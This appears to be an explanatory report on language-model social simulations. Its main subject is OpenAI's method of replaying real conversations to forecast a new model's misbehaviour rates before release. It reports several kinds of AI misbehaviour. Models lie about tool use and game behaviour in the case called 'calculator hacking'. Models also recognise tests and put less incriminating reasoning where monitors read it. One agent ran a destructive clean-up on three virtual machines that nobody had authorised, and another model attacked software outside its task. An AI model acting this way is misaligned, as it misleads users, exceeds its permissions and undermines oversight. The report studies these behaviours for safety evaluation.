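In the simulated markets, language models played AI agents. Researchers also use them to simulate hundreds or thousands of members of the public at a time, to study effects that can't be seen in a single conversation. A chatbot that repeats a rumour to one person may do little harm, but whether the rumour spreads through a town depends on who that person talks to next, who those people trust and how many have already heard it.

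These simulations extend agent-based modelling, in which researchers program many individuals and observe what their interactions produce. In this field, an "agent" is any simulated individual, with or without AI. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain the idea with a flock of starlings. The flock has no leader. Each bird responds only to its neighbours, and the flock's shifting shape results from those responses. In the best-known social example, from the early 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling modelled two groups of households that moved if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Separate districts can form under this rule even when every household would accept living in a mixed district.

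In a generative social simulation, a language model makes each agent's decisions in place of hand-written rules. Researchers give the agent a persona, such as an anxious student, and usually a memory of earlier events. At each step, the program describes the agent's situation in words, and the model writes what the agent says or does. Agents can argue or misread an announcement without anyone programming them to, but researchers can no longer see why an agent acted as it did.

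Polarisation and rumours suit this method because they spread through language and depend on many people interacting. They are also hard to study by real-world experiment, because researchers can't observe the same country both with and without a new feed, as they can with a simulated town.

### A stadium with 13,000 agents

Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?*, describe 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. They knew of no policymaking body that had previously used LLM agent simulations in its decisions. They were testing an evacuation plan rather than an AI system, but a developer studying an AI system's effect on a crowd would need the same kind of simulated people.

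| Shown to staff | Agents | What the agents did | What staff or researchers found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 100 | Students reacted online to a lockdown notice | Any real data to check it against |
| Early April 2025 | 500 | Students left a plain rectangle by its corners | Aisles, bottlenecks, disabled people, volunteers, the true size of the crowd |
| Late April 2025 | 3,000 | Students left the real stadium, guided by volunteers | Families |
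| June 2025 | Nearly 13,000 | Students and families left together, guided by 50 volunteers | – |

The first version addressed misinformation in an emergency, the problem that worried the staff most. The wording of the official notice changed how the agents reacted, but the staff did not trust the result because they had no way to check it. Much of the real discussion would take place in private channels they could not see. One director warned that acting on such a simulation could be dangerous and suggested starting with something less risky.

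The researchers settled on the graduation ceremony, an annual event they could watch. In the final version, a language model (mainly GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) received a description of each agent's surroundings, the official announcement and messages from the agent's family or friends. The model chose one of 12 destinations for the agent and, unless the agent was alone, wrote a message to the group. An ordinary program then moved the agent through the stadium and slowed it in crowds.

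The staff learned from the simulation's mistakes as well as its results. When all the agents walked smoothly at the same speed, a specialist asked about people who would need an exit with a ramp, which nobody had mentioned in the earlier interviews. After seeing the 3,000-agent version, a director concluded that volunteers stood too far from the seats, because people choose an exit before they start walking. The biggest omission became clear at the ceremony in May 2025. More than half of those present were relatives, and the worst crowding occurred where students went to find them.

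The university used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers before that ceremony. In August, the researchers made three proposals based on simulated storms and bomb threats. The staff adopted two: training volunteers to direct people far from a threat as well as those near it, and having separate procedures for different emergencies. They began studying whether the third, an extra exit in the north-western corner, was feasible. A staff member's idea for another exit, behind the stage, did less well in the simulation, and the team dropped it.

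Li and colleagues did not test whether any of these changes make people safer. Their evidence for the simulation is that an ordinary departure took about 20 minutes, as in reality, and that crowds formed in familiar places. The staff judged the resemblance from recordings and their own experience. The researchers had added the families after watching the same ceremony, so the match was not a prediction. Simple rule-following agents might have matched it too, since the positions of the aisles and exits determine much of how a crowd moves.

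Once the staff had seen the simulation reproduce a routine event, they were willing to use it for emergencies. The researchers call this a "trust bootstrap". But reproducing a routine event is a weak reason to rely on the bomb-threat results, because the way people walk out to find their parents is little evidence of how they would move if they were afraid.

### Believable agents, unproven crowds

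The stadium team at least had a real crowd to compare with. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on generative social simulations and found that 22 used subjective judgement as their only primary form of validation, and 15 of those had no other validation. In some papers, the researchers or paid online workers judged whether the agents seemed human. In others, the researchers argued that the results resembled a familiar social pattern, and in a few they asked a language model whether the agents were believable. Most of the 35 relied on a single simulation run.

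Believability is a poor test of a simulated population because each agent can seem realistic while the population behaves unlike a real one. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new feed would spread rumours faster. The answer depends on when people share a post, whose posts they share and what makes them stop, and the agents may get these wrong even if judges can't tell their posts from real ones. In one simulation in the review, agents on an imitation of Reddit copied earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. Each agent's vote could look natural even though the group followed the first few votes too closely.

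Differences between one simulated user and one person, like those found in customer service, can also grow or cancel out when thousands of agents interact. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find that researchers often present evidence that an agent works, for example that it remembers facts, as support for claims about society. A simulation needs working agents to run, but having them does not validate its results.

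### The same pattern from different causes

A simulation may reproduce a real pattern through a different mechanism from the one that produces it in reality. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, Schelling's model shows that mild preferences among households could produce segregation, but discriminatory lending could also produce it and would require a different remedy.

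Two hypothetical simulations both end with a town split into hostile camps. In the first, the split occurs because the feed promotes angry posts. In the second, the feed is harmless, but every persona is written as a committed partisan. The final maps of who talks to whom could look identical, yet changing the feed would solve the problem only in the first town.

To make such gaps visible, Zhao and colleagues propose a scale of "mechanism plausibility". They illustrate it with a hypothetical simulation of polarisation.

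| Level | What the researchers add | In the polarisation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply while the researchers watch |
| 1 | A pattern they can measure | Opinions form clusters over time |
| 2 | A proposed cause, linked to parts of the program | Agents favour views like their own, and the feed promotes popular posts |
| 3 | Evidence for that cause | Opinions come from a real survey, the feed copies a documented one, and weakening its promotion of popular posts reduces polarisation |

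A Level 1 simulation can show that a pattern is possible, and may help forecast it under similar conditions. Predicting what a new policy would do requires a claim about causes, and therefore at least Level 2. If anyone is to act on the prediction, it also needs evidence, though the scale does not specify how much is enough. The stadium simulation has some Level 3 evidence for an ordinary departure and much less for a bomb threat.

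### Changing the layout of a prompt

With language models, the way the researchers happened to write the instructions is another possible cause. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

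Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a game, and the researchers ran each version 30 times. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise their own score, but the format varied between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. With GPT-5.2, players cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0 per cent when it was a list. A researcher who used only the paragraph might have concluded that self-interested agents learn to trust each other.

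The researchers also varied how they described the game and how they showed players the earlier rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation from each kind of rewording, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

| Model | Persona's format | Description of the game | Record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
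| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

Models were often more sensitive to this change when they played copies of themselves. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against four simple programs, and by 75 when it played a copy of itself. Only one of the four programs responds to its opponent's moves, whereas a defection by one copy can lead the other to defect. The effect also grew for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it shrank for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing one agent alone would therefore not show how sensitive the group is.

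The second experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Rewriting their personas from bullet points to prose changed the share of interactions between like-minded agents for all four model families, but by at most 7 percentage points. Some other results differed from those the team had published in May, so even a robustness test can depend on the details of its set-up. For GPT-5.2, showing agents more posts had strengthened the echo chamber in the earlier experiment but made no clear difference in the later one.

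Sensitivity to wording may help explain why published studies disagree about whether language models are cooperative. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which models forgave frequent betrayal, another in which they never forgave it, and a third in which most of them took so much of a shared resource that it ran out. The studies also used different games and models, so wording is only one possible reason.

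In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye and colleagues call for audits in which researchers vary such choices and report which findings survive. They recommend modest checks for a simulation that only suggests an idea, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that recommends a policy. To limit the work, researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and list those they did not test.

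The audit distinguishes changes that should affect the result from those that should not. If a network in which friends already agree produces a stronger echo chamber, the researchers have learned where their finding applies. If writing the instructions as bullet points produces one, they have learned something about the language model. But an audit cannot establish that a result is true of people, because a simulation can give the same wrong answer however its designers phrase the instructions.

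Practice may be improving, although the evidence is mixed. Larooij and Törnberg found no study with the sensitivity analysis they considered necessary. Wu and colleagues found at least some sensitivity analysis in 20 of the 21 prominent studies they reviewed, but nine of those 20 varied only one thing.

### A crowd of average people

The paragraph and the list may both produce crowds whose members are too alike. This matters even if the average agent is exactly right. Suppose each of 100 people will repeat a rumour once a certain number of others have done so. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which sets off the second, and eventually all 100 repeat it. The average number needed is 49.5. If all 100 people instead wait for 50 others, the average barely changes, but nobody repeats the rumour.

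A small change to the original crowd can also stop the rumour. If the person who needed one other now needs two, it stops after the first person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed models of this kind in the 1970s to show how similar crowds can behave very differently. The error can also go the other way, since agents that copy each other too readily, like those on the imitation Reddit, may spread a rumour that real people would have ignored.

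Language models tend towards what Wu and colleagues call an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a game in which everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Its most frequent answers, such as 33 and 50, were also popular with people, but it chose other numbers far less often than people did. In an earlier evacuation simulation, agents followed similar paths despite having different personas. A simulation of a stadium evacuation using such agents might underestimate how many people would freeze or turn back for a bag.

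Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which compared the agents with people or other real-world evidence. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared variety, and seven of those nine found less variety among the agents than among people. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) warns of two consequences for policy: simulated members of a demographic group can all sound the same, and a simulated debate can reach a consensus that the real public would not.

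### Useful claims within limits

The method still has uses. When simulated agents get the average right but vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend making claims about the general pattern of the group's behaviour. They advise caution about exact proportions and against reading much into any one agent's story. Crude agents can still produce the right pattern, as Schelling's did, provided the effect does not depend on the unusual people whom the model leaves out. The rumour example does depend on those people, so even the general pattern would be wrong.

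A simulation can also be useful before anyone has validated it, if its users treat it as a source of questions. The missing ramp and the badly placed volunteers were worth discussing even if the agents moved unrealistically, because staff could check both points against what they knew. They could not do the same for an estimate of how many minutes an extra exit would save in a bomb threat.

Dave, Truong and colleagues keep their claims within such limits in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026). They simulated the AI industry to study what happens when benchmark designers keep their questions secret so that developers cannot tailor models to them. Language models played six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder, each making monthly decisions. Consumers followed written rules, so the simulation did not need thousands of believable simulated people.

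The researchers compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it best matched. Making the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. In the simulation, the private version of a test weighted skills slightly differently from the public one. The clinical reasoning test, for example, mostly measured knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily, so scores rose although the models served users no better.

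Dave and colleagues then checked whether the result held under other conditions. When simple rules replaced the language models, 12 of the 13 benchmarks still moved in the same direction. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the version with simple rules, a different set of starting benchmarks stopped the gap from widening on the clinical and legal tests. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not test whether any real benchmark behaves this way. They offer the finding as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. It gives benchmark designers a reason to check how a private test weights different skills, but it does not estimate how misleading real scores would be.

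### The people being simulated

A more accurate simulation of a population can also be more dangerous. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that a model of the crowd at a large event could help an attacker as well as a safety team. A model of how immigrants respond to public services could help a government improve those services or plan deportations.

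They object in particular to simulating marginalised groups without their participation. Discriminatory policies helped to produce the past records of such groups, so those records are not a neutral standard for validation. If people avoided a clinic for fear of arrest, a simulation that matched the attendance figures might make their absence look like a preference. Officials might then treat this apparent preference as a technical finding, which is harder to challenge than an openly political choice.

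Luo and colleagues want the people concerned to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, to compare its results with their own experience, and to have a formal chance to contest the conclusions. They also want the official record to name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and someone other than the commissioning body to validate the simulation.

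Participation could improve accuracy too, because people know things about their own lives that officials do not. The stadium researchers worked mainly with five university staff, although their agents represented students, relatives and people with limited mobility. The researchers did not include families until they saw them at the ceremony, where families made up more than half the crowd. Graduates or parents might have pointed out the omission at the start.

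These conditions would be hard for a rough prototype to meet, and Luo and colleagues intend them for simulations that inform consequential decisions. But a prototype can quickly become part of policy. The stadium project began with no commitment to use its results, yet within about a year the university was training volunteers with it and had recorded it in an official report meant to guide future planning.

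## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Language models make poor stand-ins for the public partly because they are too alike and too easy to deal with. OpenAI has tried using its users' real messages instead. In deployment simulation, the company takes ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. If the new model lies about using a tool in 200 of 100,000 such replies, OpenAI forecasts that it will do so about as often after release. The company can then check the forecast against the actual rate.

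In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. A program first removes names and account details.
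2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a set-up that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, then freeze the instructions that a language model uses to grade replies. The share of replies with a given fault becomes the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the researchers use the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

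If the researchers reworded a grader after release, they could not tell whether a rate had changed because of the model or because of the grader.

The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. For these nine, the grader also read the candidate model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

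The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations from business accounts or OpenAI staff, and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore describe ordinary text chats and may not hold for products that other companies build on the model.

### Users who cannot react

Real conversations include short, misspelt and unexpected messages, and testers don't have to imagine each situation in advance. But the recorded users can't respond to what the new model writes.

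Suppose a tenant asked ChatGPT about rent support and, after a vague reply, wrote "so I don't need to mention my lodger?" In the replay, the candidate model is given the conversation up to that point, including the old model's replies, and answers the tenant's last message. If it wrongly agrees, the simulation counts an error but doesn't show whether the tenant would have believed the answer, objected or asked again. The candidate model might also have asked about lodgers at the start, in which case the tenant would never have sent that message.

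In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Simulating one reply may be enough to estimate how often replies break a rule, but it cannot show what users decide after reading the reply. Bean and colleagues found that much of the chatbots' medical knowledge was lost at that stage.

### Predicting which faults would become more common

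A developer deciding whether to release a model first needs to know which faults are likely to increase. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's results with those from "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its launch decisions. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content in each of three releases, or 27 comparisons in total.

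| Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Part of the simulation's advantage comes from one category, extremist content. None of the models produced any in the challenging-prompts test, so that test predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. This is a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't detect that a fault is becoming more common. Without this category, the simulation scores 9 of 10 on large changes and challenging prompts score 7 of 10. That difference of two cases is too small to show which method is better when both give a signal.

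Only the forecasts for the last of the three releases, GPT-5.4, were blind to the outcome. The researchers made the others after the real rates were available.

### Close forecasts and a very bad one

Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7.

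The 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But the real rates varied widely between faults, from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so a forecaster who knew only which faults were usually common would get a high correlation too.

A stricter test is whether the simulation predicts fault rates more accurately than assuming each rate will match the previous model's. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

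| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but overall it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly worse. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but when the rate changed less, it was closer in only 3 of 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation only for those and the old rates for the rest.

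The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate roughly tripled. Assuming no change between models would have been more accurate.

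The forecasts in the table were also registered after GPT-5.4's release. The team had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and it registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, both of which had favoured the simulation.

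After these corrections, the simulation's estimates beat those based on challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of content. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts from March were not significantly better than either alternative.

### Separating two kinds of error

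A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own users' conversations. The model and the conversations were now the same as in live use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the environment.

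Here is an invented example for one fault:

| Source of the rate | Per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| New model replays the old model's conversations (the forecast) | 10 |
| New model replays its own users' conversations | 15 |
| New model in real use | 30 |

The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 (15 ÷ 10) and the environment for a factor of 2 (30 ÷ 15). Together they make the forecast wrong by a factor of 3. The two errors can also cancel out. If the real rate had been 10, the forecast would have been right, even though each error was a factor of 1.5.

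For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve an environment but cannot know what people will ask next month. However, each GPT-5 model replaced a fairly similar one. A model with a major new ability could attract conversations unlike any that were recorded.

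Rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week even while the same model was in use, typically by more than they differed between successive models. The most recent conversations may therefore be the best to replay. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this period, so the weekly changes do not all come from users.

### Failures too rare to appear

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. They know of no other significant new form of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Finding one fairly common fault is little evidence of how well the audit would find others.

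Rare failures are harder to find because they may never occur in the sample. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it is absent from 1 million randomly chosen conversations is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905,

so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent.

| True frequency | Expected cases in 1 million | Chance of at least one | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
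|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |

By the same reasoning, a clean result does not rule out rare failures. If testers see no failures in 1 million conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 per million, because at that rate a clean sample would occur about 5 per cent of the time. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. At 3 failures per million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300 failures a day.

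The limit also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 per million.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and no cases 37 per cent of the time.

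The limit for finding a new kind of misbehaviour was higher still. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its audit would catch any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour has to occur about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations to be almost certain to appear ten times in a sample of that size. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but this result applies only to behaviours above that rate, and only if the team's assumption is correct.

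Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by replaying more of the conversations in which they expect those failures. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations concern hacking and a certain failure occurs only in those. Replaying 1 million hacking conversations is as informative about that failure as replaying 100 million random ones. If the failure occurs 10 times in the 1 million replays, its rate is 1 in 100,000 among hacking conversations and 1 in 10 million overall.

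Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. It works only if testers guess correctly where the failures are and old conversations contain something that would trigger them. For the rarest and most serious failures, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Replayed conversations begin with real people's messages, so a model should be less likely to recognise a test and change its behaviour. The researchers measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

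First, the researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the material from each group of traditional tests as tests. These groups included mathematics, coding and attempts to provoke deception. It also classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

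A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The second measure therefore counted how often the model wrote in its chain of thought that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

The third measure was the rate of "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The rate was 62 to 76 per cent in the alignment tests and 0.12 per cent in real use.

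On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. These results support using replayed conversations for ordinary chats. However, the second and third measures count only what the model writes down, so a model that suspected a test without saying so would not raise them.

### Another model in place of the tools

Coding-agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services, and those files and services will have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased agent live access to them could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

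Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had originally given to agents built on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 imitated the tools, with four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that the same request could get the same answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the imitator could run commands
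- a database of earlier requests to tools and the replies they received
- access to network services that allowed it to read information but not change it.

The original record also included accidents such as temporary service outages. These are worth reproducing because agents often misbehave when tools fail unexpectedly.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model the real and the replayed ending of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the replay 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5 per cent when it had all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

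The judge was also built on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still notice differences. The imitator's replies can also be realistic but wrong. It might report that a file has been deleted when the real system would have refused the request, and the agent's next step could depend on that reply. More convincing evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced similar rates of misbehaviour to the original work.

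Realistic tools don't remove every hint of a test. A reply below the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that models also mention being in a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This seems to happen in real use as well as in simulations.

### Using public conversations instead

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat its main experiment. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace the private data. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

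Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That may be enough to suggest which faults deserve a closer look, but it is weak support for approving a release.

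Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought. When the grader could not read it, the average error for the honesty-related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public collections against their own private records. Such tests would also show whether the method works outside OpenAI, which supplied the models, conversations and graders for the main study.

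### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has included results from replayed conversations in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. For example, the method forecast a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms.

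The same card reported tests of the grader for misbehaviour in coding work, which rates each case from 0 to 4. A 3 is for behaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. On 21 real cases that OpenAI had rated 3, the grader gave at least that rating 97.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the grader's instructions to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The grader still gave 95 per cent of serious cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many cases of unfamiliar kinds of serious misbehaviour.

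OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) gives forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. This time OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates. If the environment distorts both simulations in the same way, the distortion cancels out. OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and that unsafe replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It decided that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk.

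Some of the predicted changes may be chance findings. The company accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm for each behaviour and did not adjust for testing many behaviours. Across 20 behaviours with no real change, that would produce two false alarms on average.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Improving a simulation between releases is sensible, but OpenAI would need to keep the old version running long enough to check its forecasts, which is the final step of its method.

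In the one comparison with real use, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit more serious misbehaviour in coding work than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its own staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. Some replayed tasks came from staff using a nearly finished version of the same model, so the comparison is not a pure test of a forecast.

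### A newer model that suspected more

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rated 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Cases rated 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The fall from 73 to 34 serious cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a rating of 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader harmful plan. The rate of such behaviour could still be as high as about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks for each model, by the rule of three.

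The result for evaluation awareness is less reassuring. Astra's rate in the simulation was more than 12 times the 0.76 per cent rate in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI considers this comparison less informative than its realism test, in which a judge picked the replayed work as real 42.6 per cent of the time. But the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older and less capable than Astra, so Astra may have noticed flaws that the judge missed.

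OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks in which neither had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases, which suggests that stated suspicion of a test does not explain its better result. These tasks could still include some in which Astra suspected a test but did not mention it in its written reasoning.

OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the grader used to detect misbehaviour. Serious cases may therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to detect. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could identify many highly destructive actions without reading the chain of thought, but subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work, is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

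Two outside groups had similar difficulties with their own simulated tests of Astra, which did not use replayed conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, by contrast, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assigned task. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell whether it would have attacked real projects.

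## Rules for deciding whether a simulation is good enough for a decision

OpenAI's replayed conversations predicted some faults almost exactly and one very badly. Whether such forecasts are good enough depends on what a developer wants to use them to decide. Medical device manufacturers have had a written procedure for judging this since 2018. They simulate, for example, whether a metal implant will crack under repeated loads, and a regulator then has to decide how far to trust the result.

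The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), gives a procedure for deciding whether a simulation is good enough for a decision. Under the standard, the evidence for a simulation should be stronger the more a decision relies on the simulation and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The FDA built on the standard in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

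### From the question to the evidence

FDA staff explained the guidance's nine steps in a 2024 webinar of the same title. The first three determine how much is at stake:

1. *State the question of interest.* It should be narrow and concern the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while "Will the implant resist fracture under the worst expected load?" is about right.
2. *State the context of use.* This describes what the simulation will contribute to the answer, and whether laboratory, animal or clinical data will contribute too.
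3. *Assess the model risk.* This combines the simulation's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence. The consequence can range from a minor inconvenience to death.

Engineers judge the consequence by asking what would happen to patients if the answer were wrong, regardless of how good the simulation is or what evidence led to the answer.

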